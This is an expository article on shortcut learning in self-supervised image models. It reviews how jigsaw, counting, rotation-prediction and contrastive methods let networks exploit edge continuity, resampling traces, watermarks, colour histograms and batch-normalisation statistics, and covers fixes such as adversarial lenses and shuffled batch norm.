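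The tiles in this version touch, so their edges line up, and Wu and colleagues did not test a gap between them. For a similar task with shuffled video clips, they trimmed 5% of the frames from both ends of each clip so that the model could not simply match the last frame of one clip to the first frame of the next. The image training still improved results on all 13 of their image benchmarks, by 1.1 to 6.1 points.

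The prompt in *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) instructs the model to match edges by checking whether colours, textures and patterns continue from one block to the next. This makes some sense for a model that can already recognise objects and needs practice with fine detail. Several of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks test fine-grained perception, so edge matching may not count as a shortcut under Noroozi and Favaro's definition.

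But solving such puzzles does not guarantee much transfer. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on puzzles of only two tiles, with an optional gap to make the grid visible. One model with 7 billion parameters went from 50.4% correct, about chance, to 98.9% when answering directly, but its average on four other visual benchmarks rose only from 79.98 to 80.10. The average rose by 3.6 points for a smaller model with nearly the same puzzle accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the models were matching edges.

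### Counting, and the traces of resizing

The 2017 paper by Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro replaced the puzzle with arithmetic. If a photograph shows four wheels, then the numbers of wheels in its four quarters should add up to four. Nobody tells the network what to count. It produces a vector of 1,000 non-negative numbers for each input, and training pushes these vectors to obey

$$\phi(D \circ x) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \phi(T_j \circ x)$$

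- $x$ is the photograph, and $\phi$ is the network's output.
- $D \circ x$ is the whole photograph shrunk to half its width and height.
- $T_j \circ x$ is the $j$-th quarter at its original resolution, so all five inputs have the same number of pixels.

A network that outputs zero for every input satisfies this equation, which is complete collapse. The loss therefore has a second term that penalises the network if the summed vector comes too close to the vector of another photograph. After training on ImageNet, only 30 of the 1,000 numbers were in use, so some of the tendency to collapse remained.

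The network can also take a shortcut by computing a histogram, which records how many pixels of each colour or texture an input contains. Suppose that every input has 100 pixels and that 40 pixels of the shrunken photograph are blue. The four quarters might have 80, 60, 20 and 0 blue pixels. The total of 160 is four times too many, so an ordinary histogram breaks the rule. If the network divides the counts by four whenever the input is a quarter, it gets 20 + 15 + 5 + 0 = 40 and the rule holds. Different photographs usually have different histograms, which satisfies the second term of the loss. The network can do all this without recognising what the picture shows, but it must be able to tell a quarter from a shrunken photograph.

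Resizing leaves traces that make this possible. To shrink an image, a program computes each new pixel from several old ones, and the common methods (bilinear, bicubic, area and Lanczos) weight the old pixels differently. Noroozi and colleagues trained one network with each method and a fifth with a method picked at random at every training step. They measured each network's error on the counting rule when the test images had been shrunk by the same method or a different one. An error of 1 means the mismatch is as large as the vector itself.

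| Method in training | Error with the same method | Largest error with another method | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.33 | 0.65 | 48.4 |
| Bicubic | 0.25 | 0.79 | 48.9 |
| Area | 0.31 | 0.95 | 49.2 |
| Lanczos | 0.19 | 1.02 | 47.3 |
| Random choice of the four | 0.29 to 0.37, depending on the test method | – | 51.4 |

The network trained with Lanczos had the lowest error on its own method and the worst detection score. Its error rose fivefold on test images resampled with the bilinear or area method, although the pictures look almost the same to a person. Picking the method at random made the error nearly constant and improved detection by 2.2 to 4.1 points.

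This test needs no labels. It shows that the networks depended on the resizing method, but not that they computed histograms. Choosing the resizing method at random may leave part of the cue in place, because the quarters are never shrunk. Any trace shared by the four methods would still distinguish the shrunken photograph from the quarters.

Colour fringes are a second way to tell the inputs apart, because they spread outwards from the centre of a whole photograph but run diagonally across a quarter of one. Training on colour images alone gave a detection score of 48.2, grey images alone 50.4, and a mixture with two-thirds grey 51.4. Noroozi and colleagues attributed the benefit of grey images to removing the fringes. But grey images also remove colour histograms as a cue, and the experiment does not show which effect matters more.

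The final network seems to have learned something beyond histograms. Its output was smallest for pictures of plain texture and largest for pictures with several objects or a single large one.

### Resampling traces in current encoders

Encoders pick up these traces even without a counting task. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the representations of 47 frozen encoders to predict how an image had been processed. For many encoders trained on images with captions, the classifiers predicted the amount of resizing with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 33% from guessing. The interpolation method used in resizing was the hardest property to predict, but accuracy for the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The traces were generally weakest in self-supervised encoders.

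*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) attributes the stronger traces to correlations between a picture's subject and how it was taken or processed. Training with labels or captions rewards a network for using these correlations. Self-supervised training uses neither, but the paper suggests that it still leaves some traces because two views of one photograph share a processing history, which helps the network match them. The experiments varied the correlations only for networks trained with labels or captions, so the explanation for self-supervised encoders remains untested.

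## Watermarks in rotation prediction, and a network trained to find shortcuts

Researchers had to alter the images used in position prediction, jigsaws and counting to keep networks from taking shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) proposed a task that they thought needed no such preparation. The network predicts whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task also has easy cues, including the text and watermarks in many photographs. Minderer and colleagues later trained a second network to find and remove such cues, and tested it on rotation prediction and three other tasks.

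### Guessing which way up a photograph goes

The loss for a photograph $X$ is

$$\text{loss}(X) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{y=1}^{4} \log F^{y}\big(g(X|y)\big)$$

Here $g(X|y)$ is the photograph after the $y$-th of the four turns, and $F^y$ is the probability the network assigns to that turn. A network that guesses gives each turn a probability of 1/4, so its loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

Gidaris and colleagues argued that a network can hardly predict an image's rotation without recognising objects. It has to find the main object, identify it, and know which way up such objects usually appear. The task normally has a definite answer because people tend to photograph things upright, although a picture of a ball might look the same at every angle. Maps of the trained network's strongest activations highlighted eyes, noses, tails and heads, and resembled those of a network trained on human labels.

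The representations were also better than those from earlier tasks. With linear classifiers trained on each frozen layer of an AlexNet, the best layer reached 38.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 34.0% for jigsaws and 31.7% for patch positions. A network trained on human labels reached 50.5%.

### Traces of the turning itself

Gidaris and colleagues also had a technical reason for choosing quarter turns. Changing a picture's scale or proportions requires resizing, which leaves traces that a network can detect, as in the counting task. To turn a picture by 90 degrees, the program swaps its rows and columns and then flips it upside down, which moves pixels without creating new values. The researchers concluded that quarter turns leave no easily detectable low-level artefacts.

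Recent work on other angles supports this choice. Most photographs are JPEG files, and JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid. Rotating the photograph by 20 degrees rotates the grid too. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to predict any angle from 0 to 360 degrees, then tested one on rotated images of pure noise with a JPEG grid. With the strongest grid, 96% of its predictions were within 5 degrees of the right angle, ignoring errors of whole quarter turns, compared with 11% for random guessing.

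In another test, Woehrer stamped a grid onto photographs at 20 degrees to their content. Two networks followed the grid on 97% of the images but predicted the correct quarter of the circle on about 90%. The grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so the networks needed the content to predict the quarter, which is all that rotation prediction requires.

This may also explain a more optimistic result in *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023). To rule out traces of the rotation software, the experimenters printed ImageNet pictures and photographed them at twelve angles. Their network could still correct the rotation, so they concluded that it had learned to use the content. But this only shows that the network can work without the traces. When traces are present, it could still use content for the rough angle and traces for the fine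 one.

Even quarter turns may leave some traces. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied mirror flips, which, like quarter turns, only move pixels. Many cameras record one colour at each pixel, in a repeating pattern, and then calculate the other two. This calculation and JPEG compression together leave a pattern that differs from its mirror image, and networks could use it to detect flips even in random noise. Random cropping hid the traces of either step alone, but not of both combined. Lin and colleagues note that their analysis applies to other symmetries, so quarter turns could have the same problem, but they tested only mirror flips.

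### Text, logos and watermarks

A bigger gap in the argument for quarter turns is that it covers only the traces left by turning. A photograph may already contain something that shows which way is up, such as a logo or, in Minderer and colleagues' example, a watermark.

A network may not need to recognise letters to use a watermark. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that many of ImageNet's carton pictures have watermarks in Chinese characters, and often a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner. A clockwise quarter turn moves a mark from that corner to the bottom left, and a half turn moves it to the top left. A network that has learned where such marks usually appear can therefore infer the angle from their position. Cropping to the centre removes many corner marks but leaves text nearer the middle.

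Lin and colleagues trained a network to recognise mirrored Instagram photographs and found that text can be a strong cue. The network was right 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and its most confident answers often involved text on clothing or in the background. With photographs without text, accuracy fell to 74%.

Text makes part of the rotation task trivial in scanned documents. Lines of text are horizontal at 0 and 180 degrees and vertical at 90 and 270, so a network can rule out two of the four answers from their direction. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Document Images*, Cosma and colleagues (2020) called this a shortcut and trained their network to recognise flips instead, because the lines stay horizontal when a page is flipped.

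### Training a network to remove the cues

Researchers had found each of these cues by noticing something odd or by guessing what a network might exploit. Minderer and colleagues wanted a method that required neither. They assumed that the cues an encoder learns first are also the easiest for an adversary to alter to make the task harder. They therefore placed a small image-to-image network in front of the encoder and trained it to make the encoder fail. They call this network a lens, but it is unrelated to the camera lenses that cause colour fringes.

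Jenni and Favaro had used a similar idea in *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018), but for a single pretext task, whereas the lens works with almost any. Their encoder learned to detect damaged images, while a "repair network" learned to make the damage harder to spot.

For each image $x_i$ with pretext label $y_i$, the lens $L$ produces an altered image $L(x_i)$, and the encoder $F$ tries to solve the pretext task on it. The encoder's loss is the usual one, summed over the altered images:

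$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} = \sum_{i} \ell\big(F(L(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The lens trains at the same time, with a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \lVert x_i - L(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

The adversarial term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ trains the lens to make the encoder fail. The other term, the reconstruction loss, is the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Without it, the lens could turn every image grey. The positive number $\lambda$ weights this loss, so a large $\lambda$ allows only slight changes.

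Minderer and colleagues considered two adversarial losses. The "full" version is the encoder's loss with its sign reversed, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}$, and it suits any pretext task. The "least likely" version works only for classification tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_i \ell\big(F(L(x_i)),\, y_i^{\text{LL}}\big), \qquad y_i^{\text{LL}} = \arg\min_{y}\, p\big(y \mid F(L(x_i))\big)$$

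Suppose a picture is upright and the encoder gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The full loss for the lens is $\log 0.90$, or about −0.11, and the lens can lower it by reducing the probability of 0 degrees, whichever wrong angles gain. The least-likely loss is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, and the lens can lower it only by raising the probability of 270 degrees, the angle that started with the lowest probability.

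The lens has 3.9 million parameters, about a sixth of the encoder's 23.5 million. It adds a computed change to the image, so it can easily leave an image unchanged. After training, it can process new images for a downstream task without the pretext labels or the encoder.

Since a later task might need the removed cues, Minderer and colleagues also kept the unaltered images. They trained the encoder on both versions in every task except exemplar matching, where there was not enough memory. For linear evaluation, they ran each image through the encoder with and without the lens and joined the two vectors. They wrote that the method therefore never reduces the information in the representation. This slightly overstates the case, because an encoder trained with the lens may have learned less about a cue than an ordinary encoder would, even for unaltered images.

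### Planting a shortcut on purpose

To check that a lens can remove a known shortcut, Minderer and colleagues added two shortcuts to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. One was a small arrow in the corner of every picture. The other was artificial chromatic aberration, which shifted the colour channels relative to each other across the whole picture. Either one revealed the picture's rotation. The researchers pretrained a network to predict rotation, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the ten classes.

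| Pretraining images | Accuracy without the lens (%) | Accuracy with the lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.8 | – |
| Arrow added | 17.8 | 76.8 |
| Colour channels shifted | 19.3 | 73.5 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the encoders pretrained with a planted cue had learned almost nothing useful about objects. The lens recovered 92% of the accuracy lost to the arrow and 87% of the accuracy lost to the colour shift, and its output images showed that it had learned to remove both cues.

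The results with planted cues are much clearer evidence of harm than the experiments with real colour fringes, where leaving the fringes in did little harm. However, the planted cues were in every picture and always indicated the right answer. Real watermarks appear in only some photographs, and real fringes are often faint, so real cues should do less damage.

### Gains on four pretext tasks

Minderer and colleagues then pretrained on ImageNet with four tasks: rotation prediction, patch position, the nine-tile jigsaw and exemplar matching. (Section 4.2.1 of their paper swaps two citations, crediting patch position to Noroozi and Favaro and the jigsaw to Doersch and colleagues.) Exemplar matching, an older relative of contrastive learning, makes eight copies of each picture with random changes to position, scale and colour, and trains the encoder to place the copies close together and other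 pictures farther away.

They compared the lens with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard form of adversarial training. FGSM calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. These are the linear evaluation results:

| Later task | Pretraining | Rotation | Exemplar | Patch position | Jigsaw |
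|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 46.6 | 43.7 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| | FGSM | 48.1 | 44.6 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| | Lens | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| Places205 (scenes) | Ordinary | 39.2 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 39.0 |
| | FGSM | 39.8 | 39.9 | 41.6 | 38.8 |
| | Lens | 40.6 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.9 |

The lens improved all eight scores, by 1.8 to 3.7 points on ImageNet and 1.2 to 2.0 on Places205. For rotation prediction, the gain was about as large as the gain from making the encoder two to four times wider. (SimCLR was an exception, since the lens did not improve its linear evaluation score.)

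Minderer and colleagues gave the ordinary encoders' classifiers two copies of the same vector, so that all classifiers had the same number of inputs. Duplicating the vector adds no information, but it raised the ordinary jigsaw score on ImageNet from 34.6% to 37.2%. When they used only the vectors for lensed images and dropped the duplicates, the lens still improved every score, by 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet.

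The FGSM results suggest that adversarial training may help partly for reasons other than removing shortcuts. On ImageNet, FGSM achieved more than 90% of the lens's gain for patch position and about 75% for rotation, though its changes to the images do not look like watermarks or fringes. The lens has a clearer advantage on Places205, where FGSM made two of the four encoders slightly worse.

Minderer and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ for each task and reported the best result. Scores varied little between training runs, so luck in picking the best of five can't explain gains of this size. However, choosing $\lambda$ this way requires labels for a downstream task.

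### Shape and texture

Minderer and colleagues also tested whether the lens made representations more semantic. They used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to answer "elephant", while people answer "knife". Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, a larger share matched the shape when the lens was used.

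That share can rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They also note that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same share as one that gets 80% and 20%.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) gives an example of this. It compares a ResNet-50 (the encoder type used in the lens experiments) trained on rotation prediction with one trained on human labels. The rotation network had a higher shape score (32.3% against 21.9%). The two networks named the shape correctly about equally often (14.2% against 13.5%), but the rotation network gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%), which accounts for nearly all of the difference in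 shape score. Hermann and colleagues suggest that texture which looks the same at every angle doesn't help predict rotation.

The lens may have had the same effect, because Minderer and colleagues report only the relative share. Better accuracy on ImageNet and Places205 is stronger evidence that the lens improved the representations.

### What the lens altered in each task

Unlike FGSM, the lens makes changes that people can interpret. Subtracting its output from the original picture shows where the changes are.

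In rotation prediction, the lens altered the heads and feet of animals and concealed text and watermarks. It made most changes near the centre of the picture, where the main object usually is, but also made strong changes in the corners, where logos often appear. In exemplar matching, the lens changed the colour of the whole picture, which suggests that the encoder can match copies by their average or dominant colour. This cue remained even though the program varied each copy's brightness and saturation and turned about two thirds of the copies grey.

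The lens trained on patch position most prominently changed the colour fringes along high-contrast edges, the cue that Doersch and colleagues had found. The jigsaw lens changed colour diffusely towards the borders of the picture and also altered edges in brightness. Minderer and colleagues infer that matching colours across tile borders is a major shortcut for jigsaws, and that blurring colour therefore helps the two patch tasks for different reasons.

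They also measured how much each lens changed each picture. The lenses for the two patch tasks tended to make large changes to the same pictures, whereas pictures that the rotation prediction lens changed a lot tended to change little under the exemplar matching lens. Training one encoder on both rotation prediction and exemplar matching might therefore work well, because a shortcut for one would probably not solve the other.

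### Which manual fixes the lens could replace

Three of the four tasks normally include random conversion to grey as a precaution. The lens could at least make up for omitting the conversion, and exemplar matching worked better with the lens and full colour than with the lens and grey images.

Minderer and colleagues removed the other precautions against shortcuts only in the patch-position task. The lens could partly replace the random shifting of patches, but not the separate normalisation of each patch's colours. They think it could not replace the normalisation because the reconstruction loss heavily penalises changing the colour of a whole image.

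The lens will tend to remove small local cues and leave global ones, because a slight change to the whole image can incur a larger penalty than a big change to a small area. Roughly, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by a barely noticeable 0.1 gives a squared-error penalty of 150,528 × 0.01, or about 1,500. Painting over a watermark of 40 by 10 pixels, with a change of 0.5 to each of its 1,200 values, gives a penalty of only 300. The difference images are therefore a biased guide to what the encoder uses, since they show the cues that could be removed with a small penalty.

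*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), which adapts adversarial removal to training with human labels, accordingly describes the lens as a way to paint over local shortcuts such as logos. A different penalty would not necessarily help. *Viewmaker Networks* (2020) trains a similar adversary for contrastive learning but gives it a fixed budget for the sum of absolute changes. By that measure, the colour shift in the example above would be 25 times as large as the watermark, instead of five times.

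### Frames from YouTube

Self-supervised learning is most attractive for large, unsorted collections, and these may contain more shortcuts than ImageNet. Video frames, for example, have station logos, credits and black borders. *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) used millions of YouTube videos, and Minderer and colleagues cite it as evidence that some pretext tasks do much worse on video frames than on ImageNet.

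To test the lens on such data, they pretrained on rotation prediction with a million random YouTube frames. Without the lens, the encoder did worse than one pretrained on ImageNet. Adding the lens recovered about half of the difference on ImageNet classification. On Places205, the encoder pretrained on YouTube frames with the lens did about as well as the one pretrained on ImageNet without it.

They also looked for the pictures on which the ImageNet lens and the YouTube lens differed most. The top pictures for the ImageNet lens all contained dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. The YouTube lens made larger changes to pictures with strong horizontal and vertical edges, and it was also more sensitive to overlaid text. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the edges matter because many videos have black bars. Like the lines in a document, bars at the top and bottom of a frame would reveal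 a quarter turn, which moves them to the sides, but not a half turn, which leaves them looking the same.

### Dogs' eyes

Removing whatever is easiest to learn can also remove useful features. In one picture of a dog, the rotation lens altered the eyes and nose even at the highest setting of $\lambda$ (2,560), which allowed only slight changes. It altered the legs only at lower settings, such as 320. Eyes and noses help in recognising a dog, but the lens cannot distinguish them from a watermark, because its loss depends only on the pretext task and the size of the change.

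Altering useful features during training may do less harm than one would expect. *Feature Dropout* (2022) found that the adversary from *Viewmaker Networks* also changes features that the later task depends on. Encoders trained with it still did well on several later tasks, often better than encoders trained with expert-designed augmentations. One possible reason is that an encoder that can't always rely on the easiest feature has to learn others as well. For example, if a dog's eyes are sometimes hard to make out, an encoder may also learn to use the legs and tail, and so recognise more dogs than one that relies on the eyes alone.

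## Colour histograms and batch statistics in contrastive learning

SimCLR's matching task resembles exemplar matching, and its designers suspected that networks can solve it through the same cue, a picture's overall colour. Contrastive networks can also find matches through a cue outside the pictures, because the output of a common type of layer depends on which pictures the computer processed together.

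### One training step in SimCLR

Chen and colleagues used batches of 256 to 8,192 pictures, with 4,096 as the default. For a batch of $N$ pictures, one training step goes as follows:

1. The program makes two views of each picture by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, which gives $2N$ views. It also resizes each crop and sometimes mirrors it.
2. The encoder, a ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers.
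3. A small network with one hidden layer, the projection head, turns $h$ into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity between every two $z$ vectors.
5. Each view takes a turn as the anchor, with $2(N-1)$ negatives. The program averages the InfoNCE loss over all anchors and updates the encoder and the head to lower it.

Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier did more than ten points better on $h$ than on $z$.

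Random cropping alone produces varied matching problems. One crop may lie inside the other, or the two may lie side by side, like the patches in the position task. If one crop shows a dog's head and the other its hind legs, a network that has learned what dogs look like can use that to match them.

### Matching crops by colour

A network can also match these two crops without learning anything about dogs. If the dog is brown and stands on a lawn, both crops are mostly brown and green. Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel values for several crops of two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar histograms, while those of different photographs did not. Distorting the colours removed this similarity.

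"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" concludes that colour histograms are enough to tell images apart. Its evidence is thin, since it compares histograms of crops from only two photographs, but a rough calculation, which is not in the paper, makes the claim plausible. In a batch of 4,096 pictures, the anchor's partner is one of 8,191 candidates, and picking it out takes about 13 bits of information. Suppose a very coarse histogram sorts pixels into eight colours, by whether each of red, green and blue is high or low, and records the share of each colour in tenths. There are 19,448 such histograms, which is about 14 bits. Real photographs use some of them far more often than others, and two crops seldom agree exactly, so a network would need a somewhat finer histogram, though not a very fine one.

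Recognising the object would not be enough to solve the task. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so a batch of 4,096 images contains about four others from the anchor's category. A network that used only the category would still have to choose between about nine views. Colour is easier to learn than the category, and it may also solve the task better.

### Which augmentations help cropping

To measure what each augmentation contributes, Chen and colleagues cropped and resized every picture to a standard size, then altered only one of the two views. Altering only one view lowers accuracy overall, but it separates the effects of the augmentations. These are the linear evaluation results on ImageNet:

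| Change to one view | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after a further random crop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further random crop | 33.1 | – |
| Colour distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Sobel filter (keeps only edges) | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Random noise | 9.8 | 39.9 |
| Blur | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 2.6 | 30.2 |

No single augmentation was enough to learn good representations, even when the network matched pairs well. Cropping with colour distortion was by far the best combination, and the order hardly mattered (accuracy was 55.8% with colour distortion first).

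Adding colour distortion to cropping raised the score from 33.1% to 56.3%. The histogram explanation concerns what goes wrong with cropping alone, so this comparison is fairer than the one people sometimes make between 56.3% and the 18.8% for colour distortion alone. The 18.8% score probably has a different cause. Without the further crop, both views show exactly the same part of the picture, so the network can match them by where the edges are.

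The rest of the table fits the histogram explanation quite well. A quarter turn leaves a picture's histogram unchanged, and blur changes it little. Adding either to cropping raised accuracy by less than two points or lowered it. Adding the Sobel filter, which discards most of the colour, raised accuracy by 13 points, and adding noise, which smears the histogram, raised it by 7. Cutout fits less clearly, because it changes the histogram somewhat but raised accuracy by less than a point. Still, the pattern suggests that a second augmentation helps if it disturbs the distribution of pixel values, and that making the views differ in other ways is not enough.

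Chen and colleagues then altered both views in the usual way and varied the strength of the colour distortion. For comparison, they trained a network with the same augmentations on human labels.

| Colour distortion | SimCLR (%) | Trained on labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 strength | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 strength | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| 1/2 strength | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Full strength | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Full strength with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |

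Stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR and slightly hurt the supervised network, although training the latter for longer would have recovered about half a point. This difference makes sense if distortion helps mainly by blocking a shortcut, because ImageNet's labels, which are the same for cars of every colour, already discourage a network from relying on overall colour. If distortion simply made networks more robust, one would expect it to help both. AutoAugment, a set of augmentations that other researchers had chosen using labels, gave the best supervised result (77.1%) but only 61.1% for SimCLR.

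### How far later work confirms the conjecture

Chen and colleagues offered this explanation tentatively, writing "we conjecture" that the shared colours of crops are a serious problem and that networks "may exploit this shortcut". Later descriptions are often less cautious. Google Research's *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, a summary for a wider audience, presents combining augmentations, without qualification, as a way to prevent trivial matches such as matching histograms.

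Some of the best later evidence comes from BYOL, a method without negatives introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020). One network takes the first view of an image and predicts the output of a second network, which takes the other view. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. The researchers reasoned that in SimCLR, a network that can pick out the match by its colour histogram gains little from learning anything else. In BYOL, the first network still has to predict any other features in the second network's output.

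They removed augmentations from both methods, training for 300 epochs and averaging three runs:

| Augmentations | BYOL (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| All except colour distortion | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| Random crops only | 59.4 | 40.3 |

Removing colour distortion lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22.2 points and BYOL's by only 9.1, as one would expect if the shortcut mainly affects methods that identify a matching view among several candidates. The evidence is indirect, since the two methods differ in other ways. BYOL's drop also suggests that colour distortion helps for other reasons, so the shortcut may not explain all of SimCLR's drop.

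The bottom row also implies that SimCLR trained on crops alone learned a good deal about shapes or textures, even if colour could have solved most of the task. An encoder that represented only colour would surely not reach 40% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories. Removing the distortion lowered accuracy by 22 points, whereas weakening it to an eighth of its strength lowered accuracy by less than 4 in the original paper. A histogram has to be fairly precise to single out one picture among thousands, so a mild distortion may be enough to make it too imprecise.

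Adding a second task that colour cannot solve also seems to help. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) reports that removing colour jitter lowered BYOL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points, but by only 0.61 points when the network also had to predict rotation, which does not change a picture's overall colour. This agrees with the suggestion from the lens experiments that the two kinds of task might work well together.

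Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, estimated how much information a representation contains about a picture's colour histogram. Stronger colour jitter during pretraining reduced both this information and accuracy on tasks where colour matters, such as identifying flowers. The experiments used SimSiam, another method without negatives, so they don't show that SimCLR behaves the same way.

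*The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) compared each picture's histogram of hues with those of its four nearest neighbours in the representation, a check much like the one that exposed the lens fringes. It measured the difference by earth mover's distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into the other. Pictures with similar colours lay closer together in the contrastive representation than in one trained on labels. In one example, all the neighbours in the supervised representation belonged to the right category but had different colours.

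These papers show that colour information is present, but not that the network uses it to find matches. A more direct test would be to train an encoder on crops alone, then recolour one view of each pair. If the encoder could no longer match the pairs, it must have been relying on colour.

### An explanation without histograms

Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, explain the benefit of augmentation in a more general way. They consider a simple classifier that compares a picture's representation with the average representation of each category, and prove an upper limit on its loss. In simplified notation, it is

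$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{sup}} \leq \frac{1}{1-\tau_K}\Big[\mathcal{R}^{\text{un}} - C + D_{\text{class}} + 5\,D_{\text{image}}\Big]$$

- $\mathcal{R}^{\text{sup}}$ is the classifier's loss, and $\mathcal{R}^{\text{un}}$ is the contrastive loss.
- $\tau_K$ is the probability that at least one of the $K$ negatives belongs to the anchor's category, and $C$ is a correction for such negatives.
- $D_{\text{class}}$ measures how far a view of one picture lies from the nearest possible view of another picture in the same category, on average.
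- $D_{\text{image}}$ is the largest distance between two views of the same picture, on average.

If an encoder represents only colour and is trained with cropping as the only augmentation, its contrastive loss and $D_{\text{image}}$ are both low, because crops of one picture have similar colours. But a red car and a blue car remain far apart however they are cropped, so $D_{\text{class}}$ is large and the limit on classification errors is high. Colour distortion can bring the two cars together by turning the red one blue. It also makes views of the same car more different, which tends to raise $D_{\text{image}}$, so Cui and colleagues expect a trade-off as augmentation gets stronger.

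On this account, colour distortion helps by linking different images of the same category. This is compatible with the shortcut explanation, because an encoder that depends on colour fails to make these links. The formula is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting accuracy. With a thousand equally common categories and 8,190 independent negatives, the factor in front of the bracket is about 3,600.

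### A cue from the other pictures in the batch

Batch normalisation, a standard layer in networks such as ResNet-50, supplies a cue that, unlike colour, is not a property of the photograph. For each channel, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, as Noroozi and Favaro did with each jigsaw tile to remove a cue, and then applies a learned scale and shift. But batch normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over a whole group of pictures, which adds a cue by making the output for each picture depend on the others in its group.

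Suppose two groups have means of 5 and 3 in some channel, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A raw value of 4 becomes −1 in the first group and 1 in the second. If the network can produce roughly the same raw value for every picture, the normalised value indicates which group the picture was in.

When researchers train a network on several processors, each one normally computes the statistics for its own share of the batch. If both views of a picture go to the same processor, both carry a trace of that share's statistics. The network can then narrow down the candidates for a matching view without using the pictures' content.

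Chen and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 pictures on 128 processor cores, or 32 pictures (64 views) per core. If each core had used its own batch statistics, a network that could perfectly identify the core from the trace they left would have had 63 candidates for each view's match instead of 8,191. The trace would have supplied about 7 of the 13 bits needed to identify the match.

### Training with and without shuffling

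The leak can be worse in MoCo. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method to provide many negatives without huge batches. One encoder processes the first view, called the query, and a second processes the other, called the key. As in BYOL, the second encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. The negatives are up to 65,536 keys from earlier batches, kept in a queue.

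The matching key is therefore the only candidate from the current batch. He and colleagues divided each batch of 256 pictures among eight processors, so each query and its key were normalised with statistics from the same 32 pictures. None of the keys in the queue came from that group. A network can identify the matching key by recognising the effect of the shared statistics, without using any information about the picture itself.

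He and colleagues noticed that their model seemed to "cheat", easily reaching a low loss without learning good representations. They plotted its first 80 epochs of training with and without a remedy that separates the query's group from the key's. Without the remedy, accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%. They measured the quality of the representation by classifying ImageNet validation pictures according to their nearest neighbours, and this accuracy soon began to fall. Longer training made the problem worse. With the remedy, the network did not learn this shortcut.

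This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the colour shortcut. The remedy changes which pictures share statistics but keeps the same pictures, augmentations and type of layer, so little else could explain the difference. He and colleagues also tested a version that compares queries with stored vectors from much earlier in training, so a query and its match have different statistics even without the remedy. This version did not have the problem. The researchers were still cautious, writing that the leak was "possibly" the reason and that the statistics "can serve as a 'signature'" of the group.

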